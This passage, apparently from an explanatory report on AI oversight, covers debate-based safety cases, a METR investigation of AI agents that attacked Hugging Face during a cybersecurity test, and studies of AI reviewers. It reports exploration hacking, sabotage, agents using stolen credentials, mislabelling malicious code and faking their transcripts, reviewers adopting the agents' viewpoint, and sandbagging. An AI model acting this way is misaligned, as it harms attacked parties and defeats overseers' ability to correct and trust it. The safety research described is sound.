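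| The system stays usually right while in use | Continued training on its answers and actions | The training has to happen often enough |
| Occasional mistakes cannot cause a disaster | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The mistakes may be coordinated |

The guarantee in the first claim is meant to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, Bob may know a strong objection to Alice's argument but not want people to hear it. If he never raises it, training never rewards him for raising it, and the debates may stabilize and look as though both sides have found their best strategies.

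One proposed test is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. The test is weak if Bob is holding back too. Buhl and colleagues also suggest predicting how much more reward the models could gain by exploring, or looking inside the models for signs of unexplored strategies. They expect a solution to need new techniques for finding such signs.

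Exploration helps only if the judge rewards the right things. If the judge has exploitable weaknesses, debaters who explore more will find more of them. The first claim therefore depends on good human input, which is part of the second claim.

The second claim compares debate with the full computation because nobody can check the system's hardest answers directly. A proof might show that the two agree, but someone still has to show that the full computation is usually right. That requires people's systematic errors to be small. It also requires the model that stands in for the human judge during training to copy people accurately, without misrepresenting their views to help the system it judges.

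Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates and comparing people's judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics. They acknowledge that good results there may not carry over to other fields, that people may have unnoticed biases, and that it is unclear how small the errors need to be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. The argument also works only if small errors in the judgments don't change the conclusion, and they propose no evidence for this yet.

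The last claim allows for some errors. Suppose a run involves 200 actions, sabotage requires ten bad actions, and each action has an independent 1% chance of being bad. The chance of ten or more bad actions is then about one in 25,000. But the average error rate would also be 1% if the system behaved perfectly in 99 runs and every action in the hundredth was bad. The developer therefore needs a limit on the error rate within each run, which is much harder to establish.

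As a further protection, a version of the system would debate each finished paper several times, and the developer would use the paper only if it passed every time. If a false paper independently has a 10% chance of passing each debate, it will pass all five of five debates once in 100,000 cases. But if the judge has a blind spot that covers the paper's main error, the paper may pass all five.

Buhl and colleagues say their argument is not strong with current techniques. They suggest combining it with separate evidence, such as tests that tempt the system to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. The combined case could be stronger than any of its parts, provided the different kinds of evidence don't fail for the same reason.

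### When METR relied on AI reviewers

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

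METR calls these AI reviewers "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they reviewed. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer judged that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on an unauthorised message board had approved the action. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares this to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers approved.

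Both reviewers were based on the same model, so the second was not an independent check on the first. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not notice any reviewer lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

The investigators had outside evidence for some of their claims. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the AI reviewers helped build a method for estimating this from the occasional moments when an agent saw the real time. METR then hid about 139,000 of those known times, one at a time, and estimated each from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the real time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Most of the known times were close to others, which made this test easier than estimating times in long gaps.

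METR also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The agent had seen the time for ten of them, and those recorded times were correct to within a few seconds. The estimates for the other ten were correct to within a few minutes. The sample was small, but the true times came from OpenAI rather than from the AI reviewers.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators randomly chose 100 messages from the agents' message board and had a reviewer search the transcripts for the action that created each one.

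| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found a likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is probably right, but with one failure in 100, the sample alone cannot rule out a figure of about 95%. The conclusion also depends on the reviewer having matched the messages correctly.

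In an earlier search with fewer transcripts, METR's reviewer traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI later searched more carefully and traced six, so the first search had missed half of the matches that could be found.

The investigators had no comparable check on the agents' motives. They read selected passages and searched repeatedly for deception, but had no known correct answers to compare their findings with. Their first search missed cases in which agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. A later search aimed at this behaviour led them to at least 96 cases. METR's claims about times and completeness therefore have much better support than its claims about what the agents intended. METR argues that people with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' mistakes, but that an investigation without AI would have been impossible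 in the time available.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how well AI reviewers find misbehaviour in logs that people had already labelled. When the reviewers wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless logs, the best of them caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging. A reviewer with these error rates would flag 80 of them along with 495 harmless ones. People would have to read all 575 flagged logs and would still miss 20 cases. But the reviewer could be very useful for estimating how common sandbagging is, because someone who knows the error rates can work back from 575 flags to about 100 real cases. Hall and Thompson reach the same conclusion about what AI reviewers are good for. The calculation works only if the error rates are the same on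 the new logs. That is uncertain because most of the sandbagging in the test came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, and sandbagging that arises by itself may look different.

### Questions about values

Someone can eventually measure whether a new train line saves commuters ten minutes, but it is less clear what could show that the saving is worth the extra noise for people who live beside the track.

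Moral realists believe moral questions have true answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, all the overseers could share a moral error, as most people in some past societies did about slavery, and there would be no answer key to reveal it. Others believe a moral answer is right if people would accept it after enough informed and careful thought. Some philosophers doubt that moral questions have true answers at all.

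If the second view is right, human judgment has an authority on values that it lacks on bridges or physics. But a leaf judgment someone makes in a minute may differ from the one she would make after a month. Researchers could test this by giving people more time, more facts and the best opposing arguments, then seeing how often they change their minds. An HCH tree might approximate a person's considered view, if dividing the thinking among many people doesn't change the conclusion.

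These comparisons cannot fully replace ground truth. People may change their minds because they understand a question better or because someone has manipulated them, and deciding which changes are improvements can require another value judgment. Buhl and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by limiting their system to AI research questions that involve no value judgments, but the developer would still have to decide which outcomes were unacceptable.

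Li, Liu and colleagues argue that people must authorise a system's goals and any changes to them, even if machines do all the routine checking. One of their examples is a chatbot that told an Air Canada passenger he could claim a discount after his trip, which the airline did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected this. Because an airline sets its own refund policy, a verdict about what the policy allows has a definite answer to match, although the airline's authority to set the policy does not make it fair.
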